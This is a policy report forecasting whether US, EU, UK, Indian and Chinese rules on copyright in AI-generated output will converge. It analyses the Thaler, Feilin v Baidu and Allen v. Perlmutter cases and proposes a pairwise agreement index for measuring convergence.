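# Will National Rules on AI-Generated Content Converge?

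## What is being forecast, and how can it be measured?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound, video and computer code from prompts, which are usually short written instructions. Courts, legislatures and copyright offices in each country are now deciding whether anyone can own this output, whether people who publish it must disclose that AI made it, and who is liable when it copies a song or a person's face. This report forecasts whether the rules in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, India and China will become alike, stay different or follow the lead of one of the five.

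### Copyright, authors and originality

Copyright is the set of rights that a creator has over a creative work such as a book, a song, a film or a computer program. *Frequently Asked Questions*, by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, divides these rights into two groups. Economic rights let the owner allow or forbid copying, performance, broadcasting, translation and adaptation, while moral rights include the right to claim authorship. Copyright covers the way somebody expresses an idea, not the idea itself, so two painters may paint the same harbour at dawn as long as neither copies the other's painting. Under the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, copyright arises without registration, and the economic rights last for at least fifty years after the creator's death. If a piece of AI output has no copyright, copyright law does not stop anyone from copying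 and selling it. Many countries also grant related rights to performers, record producers and broadcasters. Related rights resemble copyright but need no author, so they could be used to protect machine-made material.

The author is ordinarily the person who created the work. That person is generally its first owner, though in some countries the employer takes the economic rights, and the copyright term is counted from the author's death. These rules are hard to apply to a machine, which cannot own anything or die. Legislators can avoid the problem by naming a person as the author. India's Copyright Act of 1957, as it now stands, defines the author of a computer-generated work as "the person who causes the ..." (quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026).

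Originality is the minimum creative choice a work needs to have copyright. The bar is lower than the everyday word suggests. According to the European Space Agency's guide *Protecting a work under copyright law*, the ideas may be old, but the form of expression must be the author's own creation. *A Comparative Framework For AI Regulatory Policy*, a 2025 report by Mazzi and Di Lazzaro for the Montreal research centre CEIMIA, collects several countries' versions of the test: French judges look for the author's personality in the work, Canada's Supreme Court asks for skill and judgment that are more than mechanical, and Japan's Copyright Act defines a work as a creative expression of human thoughts and emotions. All three tests require a person whose choices a judge can examine.

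Each country's copyright law also applies only inside that country. The Berne Convention has made national laws similar in many respects and obliges members to protect foreign works as they protect their own, but it does not create a worldwide copyright. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has tried to register pictures in both the United States and India with his AI system as their author. The US Copyright Office refused him because the law requires a human author. A federal appeals court agreed in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. India's Copyright Office refused him in August 2026 on narrower grounds. It accepted that an AI-generated work can have copyright, but turned him down because he would not amend the entry that named the AI as author, as Thyagarajan reported in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*.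 The Indian decision is provisional because the Delhi High Court took up an appeal in November, according to Thyagarajan's *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author*.

### Four questions that need separate answers

The most basic of these questions is whether AI output can have copyright when no human made the creative choices. People often confuse this with whether an AI system can be an author. The Indian order shows why the two questions differ. Business Standard's *AI Copyright* (2026) noted the oddity that the picture qualified as original but still failed to get registration, because originality, authorship and ownership are three separate tests. A country can refuse to recognise machines as authors and still give copyright to the person who set the machine going, as British law does for what it calls computer-generated works.

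The next question is how much human input makes someone the author of an AI-assisted work. The United States refused copyright for *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture that came almost entirely from the image generator Midjourney, and WIPO's *The AI and IP landscape* gives the refusal as a leading example. By contrast, the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI image whose maker, according to Mazzi and Di Lazzaro, had written more than 150 prompts and refined the result step by step.

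Labelling rules require that viewers be informed but do not give anyone ownership, so a film can have full copyright and still need a label. China's 2023 measures on generative AI services require identification of AI-generated content, and the EU also stresses labelling, as *From Imitation to Innovation* (2025) records. Because labelling has little to do with ownership, two countries can agree on one and disagree on the other.

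The remaining question is who is liable when output copies a protected work or a real person. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI*, list output that reproduces protected content, styles or identities as a risk distinct from the unauthorised use of training data. In a case that the news publisher Like Company brought against Google, a Hungarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a chatbot's provider commits a new act of copying when the chatbot's answer matches a protected text. Imitations of people raise further problems because a voice or a face is not a "work". The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the term "digital replica" for a realistic digital imitation of an individual's voice or appearance, and the Office covered the subject in a separate report from the one on copyrightability.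 Whether developers may train models on copyrighted works without permission is a separate question, relevant here only where it affects output.

### Three outcomes, and how to tell them apart

Holzinger and Knill's *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (2005) defines convergence as the growing similarity of policies over time. Measuring it therefore requires comparing the jurisdictions' rules at two dates. If all five jurisdictions increased the human input they require by the same amount, their rules would not have converged, because the gaps between them would be unchanged.

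On any one question, convergence means that fewer than four of the five jurisdictions shared a rule in December 2026 and at least four share one at the later date. The threshold of four is a convention. Requiring all five would let a single jurisdiction prevent convergence, while requiring only three would count a bare majority as a common rule. Lasting difference means that fewer than four share a rule at the later date, whether the gaps have persisted or widened. A smaller movement, such as from two jurisdictions sharing a rule to three, is worth recording but still counts as lasting difference.

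Following a dominant jurisdiction is a special case of four or more jurisdictions ending up with similar rules, and identifying it takes more evidence. One jurisdiction must have had the rule first and kept it while the others moved toward it. *Methodological Pitfalls of Convergence Analysis* (Holzinger, 2006) describes a suitable measure, the change in each country's distance from a chosen reference policy. There should also be documents showing the influence, such as a ministry's drafting notes that cite the foreign statute. Without them, the likelier explanation may be what Holzinger and Knill call independent problem-solving, in which governments under the same pressure reach the same answer on their own, and the case should be counted as plain convergence.

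None of the three definitions covers the case in which four or five jurisdictions already share a rule and keep it, leaving no room for further convergence. Holzinger calls this saturation. The rule that an AI system cannot be an author may already be close to saturation, and counting that agreement as new convergence would overstate the trend.

### Statutes, courts and firms

Countries can have similar rules on paper but apply them differently, or have different rules that work similarly in practice. Holzinger and Knill separate the policies a government adopts from what those policies achieve, and warn that adopting a programme is a poor predictor of carrying it out. For AI output, the text of the statute, the results courts reach, and the conduct of firms all matter.

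On paper, the British rule on computer-generated works sets the United Kingdom well apart from the United States, but the government has consulted on abolishing it, partly because people hardly use it. Chinese courts are known for being generous to people who use AI tools, but on 16 September 2025 a Chinese court dismissed a claim because the plaintiff could not prove with concrete evidence how the creative process had gone, according to IIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers. An American court might well have reached the same result for different reasons. One dismissal is not enough to show a pattern, and it may reflect the plaintiff's record-keeping more than the law.

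Firms' conduct can converge without any change in the law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that, in every legal system it covers, firms that hope to own their output need to record what people contribute to it as the work goes along. That is too strong for Britain, where the statute requires no human author. But a company that sells in all five markets has to satisfy the strictest of them, and keeping one set of records is cheaper than keeping five.

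The best thing to score is the rule in force, meaning the statute as courts and the responsible office currently apply it. Firms' behaviour needs a separate description because nobody collects comparable figures on it for all five jurisdictions.

### The agreement index

Holzinger's pair approach compares each country with every other country instead of measuring them all against an average. The agreement index applies this approach to legal rules by taking the share of jurisdiction pairs that have the same rule on a question, from 0 (every pair differs) to 1 (every pair agrees).

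Five jurisdictions form 5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 10 pairs. Suppose three of them require a human author and two do not. The three form 3 agreeing pairs and the two form 1, so 4 of the 10 pairs agree and the index is 0.4. If one of the two adopts the requirement, the four that now have it form 6 agreeing pairs and the index rises to 0.6.

| Split among five decided jurisdictions | Agreeing pairs out of 10 | Agreement index |
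|---|---|---|
| All five alike | 10 | 1.0 |
| Four and one | 6 | 0.6 |
| Three and two | 4 | 0.4 |
| Three, one and one | 3 | 0.3 |
| Two, two and one | 2 | 0.2 |
| Two, and three that each stand alone | 1 | 0.1 |
| All five different | 0 | 0.0 |

Low values of the index need careful interpretation because the minimum depends on the number of possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, the five can split no more evenly than three against two, so maximum disagreement gives an index of 0.4. On a question with three possible answers, the minimum is 0.2. An index of 0.4 may therefore describe quite different situations for labelling and authorship. The index also does not show which rule is prevailing, and it gives the United Kingdom the same weight as China.

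Some jurisdictions have not settled their rules. In Israel, which is outside the five, Mazzi and Di Lazzaro found that neither the statute nor the courts had directly addressed copyright in AI output. Counting two undecided countries as similar would be a serious mistake, because it can reverse the finding. Holzinger compared 40 environmental policies in 24 countries from 1970 to 2000. When she rated two countries without a given policy as similar, overall similarity fell from 0.82 to 0.74, a slight divergence. When she rated them as dissimilar, it rose from 0.03 to 0.65, a convergence.

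She prefers to rate such pairs as dissimilar. That suits environmental policy, where having no policy is a real difference from having one, but it would be misleading for a court that has not had a case yet. The agreement index therefore leaves out undecided jurisdictions, and their number appears next to the result. If three jurisdictions have decided the same way and two are undecided, the index is 1.0 on 3 pairs, which is much weaker evidence than 1.0 on 10 pairs.

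Leaving out undecided jurisdictions can also distort the index. If three jurisdictions have decided the same way and a fourth then decides the other way, only 3 of the 6 pairs agree, and the index drops from 1.0 to 0.5 even though no jurisdiction has changed its position. The remedy is to calculate the index twice, once for all jurisdictions that have decided and once for those that had decided at both dates. A jurisdiction whose rule is under appeal, such as India, counts as decided, with a note that the answer may change.

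### Why the answer depends on how finely one looks

Lawyers comparing the same countries reach different conclusions about how similar their rules are. IIPLA describes a prevailing global approach in which copyright depends on demonstrable human creativity. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) cites a 2024 EU Council questionnaire that found general consensus on the need for "significant" human involvement. But DLA Piper's *AI and copyright* (2026) says the United States has taken its own approach, which is less permissive than that of many other jurisdictions, most notably China. These statements are compatible because countries can agree that a human must contribute while disagreeing about how much.

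Two broad surveys have the same problem. A July 2026 benchmark by Cullen International, a firm that tracks regulation, covers 14 jurisdictions, including all five. Human authorship is the dominant requirement in the benchmark, but several Asian countries are exceptions. It lists only Japan and Korea as explicitly recognising some form of copyright in AI-generated content. It separately notes that China has guidelines under which courts can recognise copyright where there is original human input in the prompts, the parameters or the later editing. The previous edition, *Global trends in copyright and AI* (2025), also counted three jurisdictions that explicitly protect output with an identifiable human contribution.

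China, Japan and Korea are smaller exceptions than they first appear. All three still require some human involvement, and in the United States, too, a person who selects, arranges or reworks AI output can have copyright in that contribution. The three seem to differ partly because their authorities have stated their position explicitly and partly, in China's case, because of a willingness to find creativity in the prompts themselves. Cullen's key findings do not list the United Kingdom as an exception, although its statute provides for works with no human author. A classification based only on that provision would divide the countries differently.

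The index can be calculated from Mazzi and Di Lazzaro's table of 13 jurisdictions, which covers the United States, the United Kingdom and China, but not India, and represents the EU through France, Germany and Slovenia. All 13 refuse to recognise AI as an author, so all 78 pairs agree and the index is 1.0. The table lists four jurisdictions as having a special framework for AI-generated works (China, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States) and nine as having none, so 6 + 36 = 42 pairs agree and the index is 0.54. The four frameworks also differ. Ukraine has created a new right for output with no human author, whereas the US Copyright Office has issued guidance and rejected any new right. Classifying the four by what their frameworks contain would lower the index further.

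One column of the same table lists all 13 as protecting AI-generated works, but according to the accompanying text, several of them, including South Korea and Germany, give no copyright to output without human input. The column makes sense only if "AI-generated" includes works that a person helped to make. An index computed from it would be 1.0, but it would be worthless because it wouldn't show whether the rules agree on output made without human input.

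In other fields too, countries converge more on broad policy than on its details. In Holzinger's data, convergence from 1970 to 2000 scored 0.27 for whether countries had a policy, 0.24 for the type of instrument and 0.12 for the exact limit values. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports convergence in the institutions and form of AI governance, but little in binding duties on the companies that build the models.

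The wording of each question therefore has to be fixed before anyone scores the answers. Human input needs two questions, one asking whether copyright requires any human creative contribution and the other asking whether prompts alone can supply it.

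## Can a work with no human author have copyright?

Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in the same picture in the United States and India. *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* shows railway tracks running through a stone archway into dense greenery. He maintains that his AI system made it on its own, and both applications named the system as author and Thaler as owner. The two offices have therefore judged the same work under different laws. The comparison is imperfect because Thaler told the Indian office much more about his own part in making the picture than he had told the American one.

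### The American refusal

Thaler applied to the US Copyright Office in May 2019 to register the picture. His form named his system, the Creativity Machine, as the author and described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". The Office refused because no human being had created the work. He asked it twice to reconsider, arguing among other things that the picture was a work made for hire, a category in which an employer counts as the author of what its staff produce. The Office's Review Board answered that he had no contract with the machine. A federal district court upheld the refusal in 2023. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, agreed on 18 March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the leading American ruling on the question.

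The Copyright Act of 1976 does not define "author", so Judge Patricia Millett, who wrote for the three judges, worked out the meaning from the rest of the statute. An author owns the copyright from the moment of creation, which requires a legal capacity to own property. The term normally runs for the author's life plus seventy years. Surviving spouses and children inherit some of the author's rights, a transfer needs a signature, and joint authors must intend to merge their contributions. A machine has no property, heirs, signature or intentions, and the Act mentions machines only as tools. Millett conceded that no single provision settles the matter, because many human authors have no children, and married women in the nineteenth century could be authors even when the law barred them from owning a copyright. But she argued that the provisions together describe a human being. She also noted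 that the Copyright Office had required a human origin in its 1973 manual. Because Congress used the word "author" again three years later, she inferred that it had accepted the Office's reading.

The judges did not decide whether the Constitution requires a human author. If it does, Congress could not change the rule by ordinary legislation. The judges also did not consider whether building and using the machine made Thaler the author, because he had not argued this before the Copyright Office. The Indian Registrar later had to answer that question.

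Thaler asked the Supreme Court whether AI output can have copyright without a "direct, traditional authorial contribution" by a person, according to *Thaler v Perlmutter*, a page from his own side's Artificial Inventor Project. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court, advised the justices not to take the case (IPWatchdog, *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image*, 2026). They refused it without comment (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The refusal does not endorse the lower court's reasoning, and another appeals court could read the Act differently, but in practice the rule is national because the Copyright Office applies it to every application. Congress has not stepped in either. Giella's *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright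 questions* (2026) cites a November 2026 report by Congress's research service, which found that courts are applying existing doctrine to AI without any statute made for it. The copyright bills she describes deal with model training, and none would change who can be an author.

Thaler's case is about as extreme as it could be. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) reports that he told the firm's lawyers he had neither prompted the system nor edited the picture afterwards. A copyright scholar writing in Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* welcomed the appeal ruling but expected it to have little practical effect. That seems right, because few people who sell AI output have any reason to insist that they contributed nothing to it. The harder American disputes concern people who wrote hundreds of prompts and want them to count as authorship.

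### The Indian order

In India, Thaler called his system DABUS. He applied there in May 2022 and was still waiting for a decision in April 2026, when the Delhi High Court told the Copyright Office to decide the application, preferably within eight weeks, according to Bar and Bench's *Can AI artwork get copyright?*. The Registrar of Copyrights, Unnat Pandit, held three hearings and appointed a senior advocate, Rajeshwari Hariharan, as *amicus curiae*, an independent adviser on the law. Pandit's reasons, dated 31 August 2026, are in the Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026).

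Pandit first considered originality. In May his office had objected that a neural network merely completes statistical patterns, whereas Indian law requires creativity that comes from human intellectual effort. He dropped the objection in August. Under the governing case, the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Eastern Book Company v. D.B. Modak*, a work need not be novel but must show a minimal degree of creativity. Pandit applied that test to the finished picture and found it original, because its arrangement of forms, colours and space was not fixed in advance and nobody had shown that it copied an earlier work. In his view, the statistical process that produced a picture does not determine whether the result is commonplace or copied. Hariharan had also pointed to section 2(d)(vi), a clause on computer-generated works that has been part of the Copyright Act since 1994. He argued that the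 clause would apply to almost nothing if originality always required a person to choose the expressive elements.

Authorship came next. Under section 2(d)(vi), the author is the person who causes the work to be created. Thaler argued that DABUS was the immediate cause of the picture and that he was only an "upstream" cause. Pandit found no such distinction in the Act and asked who was responsible for the work's coming into existence. On Thaler's own account, he had:

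- taken the photographs on which he trained the system;
- selected the thesaurus entries and English sentences that went with them;
- written short descriptions linking the words to the images;
- configured the system and started the process.

That was enough to make him the person who caused the work. Owning or designing the machine would not have been enough, because Pandit required a connection between the person's acts and the particular work.

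DABUS could not be the author because a "person" in the Act means someone the law already recognises as a person, such as a human being or a company. Thaler's side had once compared DABUS to a Hindu idol, which Indian law treats as a legal person for limited purposes. Pandit replied that an idol is a legal person before any human represents it, so a piece of software does not become a legal person just because someone is willing to represent it.

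Both offices drew on *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), in which the US Supreme Court held that the photographer who had posed and lit Oscar Wilde was the author of the photograph. The US Copyright Office cited the case when it refused Thaler's application. Pandit cited it, as persuasive rather than binding authority, for the idea that an author is the "effective cause" of a work, and used that idea to explain why Thaler was the author. Judges in different countries can evidently reach different conclusions from the same authorities if their statutes differ.

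Nanda and Subramanian (2026), in *Originality Without Authorship*, identified a weak point in the order. Pandit described the author as the mastermind who has ultimate creative control over a work, then gave Thaler that role largely because he had set the process going, which is not the same as controlling the result. On Thaler's account, nobody controlled the picture's composition, so a court that took the mastermind standard literally might find that it had no author. Nanda and Subramanian also doubt whether the "discernment" that *Modak* requires can describe a computation that involves no judgement. Singhal (2026) made a broader objection before the decision, arguing in *Can the Indian Copyright Act Accommodate Fully Autonomous AI Generated Output?* that the Act's structure and purpose centre on human beings.

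Even if the order stands, its effect may be limited. Thaler built his own system and supplied its material, so he was easy to identify as the person behind the picture. MLex, a regulatory news service, pointed out that businesses using someone else's generative tool still do not know when prompting, selecting and editing amount to authorship.

### Why the Indian application failed

Accounts of the failure differ in emphasis. Thyagarajan, writing for the Indian legal news site Bar and Bench, attributed it to Thaler's refusal to amend the author entry. Ryan Abbott (2026), in *Indian Copyright Office makes landmark decision on AI-generated works*, described a "separate procedural issue". Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, argued Thaler's American appeal and appeared for him at the Indian hearings. He wrote that Thaler's side had proposed naming Thaler as the author while explaining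 that AI had generated the work.

The order supports part of each account. At the hearing on 24 June 2026, Pandit offered Thaler the chance to put his own name in the author's column. Thaler's side did suggest this, but only if the register also recognised DABUS as the generator, and they never filed an amended form. Pandit held that he could not turn a conditional offer into an unconditional correction. Abbott omits the condition, but he is right that the obstacle could be removed, since the order leaves Thaler free to pursue a remedy with the author correctly identified. Still, calling the defect "procedural" understates it. If DABUS is the author, it is also the first owner under section 17 of the Act, and because it cannot sign an assignment, the copyright cannot lawfully pass to Thaler.

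India's office has found that a picture made without human control over its final form is original and that a particular man is its statutory author, but it has not registered the picture. Pandit could have rejected the application solely because DABUS is not a legal person. His favourable findings were therefore not strictly necessary to the outcome, so a court may give them less weight.

India's earlier practice is not a clear guide either. The Indian Copyright Office once registered an AI tool called RAGHAV as co-author of an artwork with its user, Ankit Sahni, a lawyer who later represented Thaler. After the office issued a withdrawal notice, Sahni argued that the Registrar could only ask a high court to correct the register (quoted in Managing IP's *Indian Copyright Office issues withdrawal notice to AI co-author*). Mishra (2026) writes in *Who owns the machine's imagination?* that the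 office did withdraw the tool's co-author status, leaving Sahni as sole author.

Thaler's appeal is now before Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav of the Delhi High Court, who on 26 November 2026 asked the Copyright Office to respond and listed the next hearing for March 2027. Accounts of the appeal differ. Thyagarajan presented it as a test of whether an AI system can be an author, whereas Abbott had said in September that it would seek to have Thaler himself recognised as author and producer. If Abbott's description still holds, Thaler has no reason to challenge the finding on originality, and it may survive without much argument. A judge who reopened it could draw on American reasoning. In a separate suit in March 2026, counsel for Google read passages of the D.C. Circuit's opinion to the court, according to an order of the Delhi High Court (2026).

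The government could also change the answer by amending the Act, but a minister told Parliament in February 2024 that the existing law was adequate for AI-generated works and that no amendment was proposed. A government committee finished a first working paper on AI and copyright in December 2025 and promised a second, on copyright in AI output, within two months. By 4 October 2026 the committee had not prepared it, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). The High Court may well rule before the committee reports.

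### Britain's protection for works without an author

India's clause resembles an older British one. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates with no human author. It treats the person who makes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. The UK Government considers, in its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that for a general-purpose chatbot or image generator this will usually be whoever typed the prompt. Lord Young, the minister who introduced the law, wanted people to invest in artificial intelligence with confidence. His department was also thinking of weather maps, statistical data and the output of expert systems, which were expensive to produce at the time and did not clearly have copyright.

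Literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works have copyright only if they are original, and section 9(3) does not exempt computer-generated works from that requirement. In 1988 English judges asked mainly whether the author had used independent skill and labour. They later adopted the EU's test, which the Court of Appeal applied in *THJ v Sheridan* in 2023. Under that test, an original work is its author's own intellectual creation and reflects the author's personality and creative choices. This is hard to apply to a computer-generated work, which by definition has no human author.

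Some lawyers conclude that section 9(3) can never apply. The government thinks a court would be unlikely to agree, because Parliament plainly meant the section to have some effect, but it admits that no case law explains what an original work without a human author would look like. One answer, from Pandit's order, is to judge the finished work for originality and treat authorship as a separate matter of attribution. A British judge would find that harder to adopt, because the British test refers expressly to the author's personality, whereas India's *Modak* test requires a little creativity.

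It is therefore uncertain whether *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* would have copyright in Britain. Thaler could easily be identified as the statutory author because he made the arrangements, but it is doubtful whether the image is a work that copyright protects.

The government may repeal the protection. In its March 2026 report, it proposed to keep monitoring how the protection is used and to remove it if there is no evidence of its ongoing value. Of the online respondents who answered the questions on computer-generated works, 78% opposed keeping the protection. But fewer than half of the consultation's 11,520 responses dealt with the subject, and most came from the creative industries, often as template letters. The 78% therefore reflects the strength of a campaign at least as much as informed opinion. Better evidence against the protection is that few AI companies defended it. OpenAI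 told the government that removal would not affect it because it does not claim copyright in its output. However, about a third of respondents answered a question about how removal would affect their own organisation, and 41% of those predicted a negative effect, most often because they feared confusion.

Repeal would mainly affect AI-generated text and still images, including pictures like Thaler's. Works in which a person used AI as a tool would keep their copyright. So would sound recordings and films, which British law protects as investments whether or not anyone was creative. A recording of birdsong has the same protection as a recording of a choir. An AI-generated song would therefore lose copyright in its tune and lyrics but keep it in the recording. The EU has similar related rights in recordings and films. The Indian Act requires originality in literary, dramatic, musical and artistic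 works but does not state that requirement for films and sound recordings, and it names the producer as their author. American law does not protect recordings in this way, because a sound recording there must itself be a work of authorship.

No bill to repeal section 9(3) appears to have followed. On 13 October 2026 Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons committee on culture and media, wrote to the minister that the government had "yet to set out what regulatory action it intends to take" on AI and copyright. She asked which minister was now responsible for the subject. Her six questions included digital replicas, labelling and licensing, but none concerned computer-generated works, which suggests that few in Parliament oppose repeal but nobody there is pressing for it. *Copyright and AI* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya's reading of the report, rated removal as likely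 but deferred. *Time to repeal section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act* (2025) makes the academic case for repeal, drawing on the section's lobbying and drafting history. Until Parliament acts, the protection remains in force.

### The European Union's untested answer

EU law has no counterpart to section 9(3). To have copyright as an authorial work, a picture or text must be its author's own intellectual creation, a test Britain inherited. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, extended this standard to copyright generally in *Infopaq* (2009) and explained it for photographs in *Painer* (2011). A portrait photographer gives the picture a personal touch through free and creative choices, such as the background, the sitter's pose, the lighting and the angle.

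It looks hard for Thaler's picture to pass this test. He took the photographs he fed into the system, and those may well have their own copyright. But he says he did not choose the composition of the final image, and the test is about choices that show in the work itself. The British government's report concludes that such output is unlikely to have copyright in the EU, because the court has tied originality to human creativity and personal expression.

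The EU's Court of Justice answers questions that national judges refer to it, and it has not yet ruled on whether output with no human author can have copyright. It seems unlikely to allow this, since it would have to find a personal touch in a work that no person shaped. A member state that wanted to protect such output would probably have to create a separate right, as Ukraine has done outside the EU.

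### China and *Feilin v Baidu*

A Chinese court faced this question early, when Beijing Feilin Law Firm sued Baidu over a copied report. In September 2018 the firm had published an analysis of film-industry lawsuits on the messaging platform WeChat, and a copy without the firm's name soon appeared on a Baidu platform. Baidu argued that the report had no copyright because legal-database software had produced it. The Beijing Internet Court ran the same kind of search through the software and compared the result with the published article. It found that the firm had written its own text, and in April 2019 it ordered Baidu to pay 1,000 yuan in damages plus some of the firm's costs.

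The judges also considered the report that the software had generated by itself. They accepted that such a report might show some originality, but held that a written work must be created by a natural person. The software's developer had not carried out the search, and the user had only entered keywords, so neither was the author, and the software could not be one. The judges still held that others could not freely take the report. They found that the user had a legitimate interest in it and could indicate that interest in a suitable way, but not by signing as its author.

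The Chinese and Indian decisions are closer in reasoning than their results suggest. Both accepted that a machine's output may look original but refused to call the machine an author. Pandit had a provision that supplied a human author instead, section 2(d)(vi), but the Beijing judges had none, so they found that there was no work.

Chinese courts have since upheld copyright in several AI images. In the two cases described in the British government's report, the plaintiff had determined details of the image through prompts or had edited it with other software. Those rulings concern how much human input is enough, and they do not contradict *Feilin*. Thaler, who says he did neither, would probably lose under the reasoning in *Feilin*, though a judge might count his photographs and descriptions as human input. *Feilin* has limited authority because it comes from a court of first instance and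 Chinese judges are not bound by earlier decisions in the way that American and British judges are.

### One shared answer and one split

None of the five jurisdictions recognises an AI system as an author. American judges based this on the wording of the Copyright Act, and Pandit based it on the meaning of "person". The Beijing court required a natural person. British law gives authorship to whoever made the arrangements for creating the work, and the EU's test assumes a human personality. All 10 pairs of jurisdictions agree, so the agreement index is 1.0 and further convergence on this point is not possible.

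They split over whether output can have copyright when no human made the creative choices.

| Jurisdiction | Copyright without a human author? | Basis in December 2026 | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Copyright Act, as the appeals court read it in 2025 | An Act of Congress or a later Supreme Court case |
| European Union | Probably not | Court of Justice's originality test | The court's first ruling on the point |
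| United Kingdom | Yes, on paper | Section 9(3) | Repeal, which the government has proposed |
| India | Yes, provisionally | Section 2(d)(vi), as the Registrar applied it | The appeal in the Delhi High Court |
| China | No | *Feilin v Baidu* | A higher court or new legislation |

The EU counts as undecided, which leaves two jurisdictions on each side. The US and China agree, as do Britain and India, so 2 of the 6 pairs agree and the index is 0.33. If the Court of Justice rules as most lawyers expect, the EU will join the US and China, making the split three to two and the index 0.4. Either British repeal or a Delhi judgment overturning Pandit's finding on originality would then put four of the five on the same side, which meets the definition of convergence.

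## How much human input makes a person the author?

Thaler says he did not shape the final form of his picture. Most people who use image generators do more. They revise their prompts, run the program again, keep the version they like best and perhaps retouch it. Authorities in all five jurisdictions accept, or can be expected to accept, that a person can become the author of an AI-assisted work. They agree much less on how much that person must do, and the hardest case is someone who only writes prompts.

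### The American rule on prompts

The US Copyright Office worked out its approach on *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel that Kristina Kashtanova wrote and illustrated with pictures made in Midjourney. The Office limited the registration to the text and to Kashtanova's selection and arrangement of the material (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Makes AI Authorship Policy Official*, 2023). It excluded the pictures, although Midjourney had generated them from Kashtanova's script (Bui, *Copyright Protection in the Age of Generative AI*, 2026). In effect, the registration protects the book as a whole but doesn't stop anyone from copying a single picture.

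The US Copyright Office set out its position in January 2025, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*. It had received more than 10,000 comments, about half of them on whether AI output can be copyrighted. Most of those commenters agreed that purely machine-made material should not be, but they were divided over material to which a person had contributed. The Office saw no need for new legislation and said each case would depend on its facts.

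The US Copyright Office came close to a general rule on prompts. According to the passages quoted in Barry Sookman's *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (2025), the Office regards a prompt as an instruction that conveys ideas, which copyright does not protect. A long prompt may contain creative expression, but the writer does not control how the system turns it into a picture. Law360's *AI Art Needs Human Input For Copyrights, Gov't Report Says* reports that the Office relied on evidence that AI systems add things nobody requested, leave out things that were requested, and give different results for the same prompt.

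The Office did not accept two arguments that commenters made for treating a person as the author. Some suggested that repeatedly revising a prompt should count. Others, the law firm Schwabe reported, argued for "authorship by adoption", in which a person becomes the author by picking the output that best matches what they had in mind.

It left three routes to protection. A person's own work may still be visible in the output, for example when someone feeds in a drawing and its lines survive. A person may select or arrange AI material creatively, as Kashtanova did. Or a person may alter the output enough that the changes are themselves original. The arrangement route can cover a single image. Daily Journal's *Courts grapple with copyright limits as AI training lawsuits surge* describes *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture made entirely of AI-generated parts. The Office first rejected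 it, then registered it after the applicant showed control over the placement of each part.

The US Copyright Office is less hostile to AI than its reputation suggests. By January 2025 it had registered hundreds of works containing AI material, and a year later it said the total was in the thousands. But each registration covers only the human contribution, which may be very small in some works.

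### *Allen v. Perlmutter*

The leading challenge to this rule comes from Jason Allen, who made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), its main court filing in the case, recounts that Allen applied to register the picture in September 2022, named himself as sole author and did not mention AI. The picture had won a state art competition, and the Office learned from press coverage that he had used Midjourney. Allen then said he had entered prompts at least 624 times, but he refused to reveal them, saying that this would be like explaining a magic trick. Midjourney answered each prompt with a grid of four images, or roughly 2,500 in all. He picked one, asked for variations, chose a result, corrected flaws in Photoshop and enlarged it with upscaling software.

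The Office offered to register what Allen had added in Photoshop if he gave up his claim to the rest. He declined and sued in Colorado in September 2024.

The Office compares Allen to a collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and sends back several attempts before accepting one, but does not paint anything. A person can still be the author of a work without making it by hand. In one older case, a court treated a man as the possible author of a composite map because he had directed the printer in specific detail and the printer had only transcribed his design. The Office argues that Midjourney does much more than transcribe. It cites a prompt for a white bunny with low ears, which produced several bunnies with high ears and one with an ear missing. It also cites a request for a "celadon owl pitcher", which produced twelve quite different pitchers. The Office uses the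 624 attempts against Allen too, reasoning that someone who controlled the result would not have needed so many.

Allen's side replies that photographers receive copyright even when chance plays a large part in the picture, and that the Office has never required them to have precise control. The law firm Romano Law reports that he spent more than 100 hours on the work, but the hours will not help him, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist* (1991) that effort does not earn copyright. The argument about chance is better. A street photographer does not decide who walks past but does choose where to stand and when to press the shutter, and those choices fix features of the picture. Allen's strongest claim is that he exercised taste in rejecting some 2,500 images. The case depends on whether choosing a finished picture can count as making it.

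Both sides had filed their arguments by early 2026, and Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) listed the case as pending on 28 May. No ruling appears to have followed by early December. Allen sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge overturn an agency's decision if it was arbitrary or contrary to law. The judge looks only at the record the agency had, and could uphold the refusal simply because Allen would not limit his claim, without deciding whether prompts can ever be enough for authorship.

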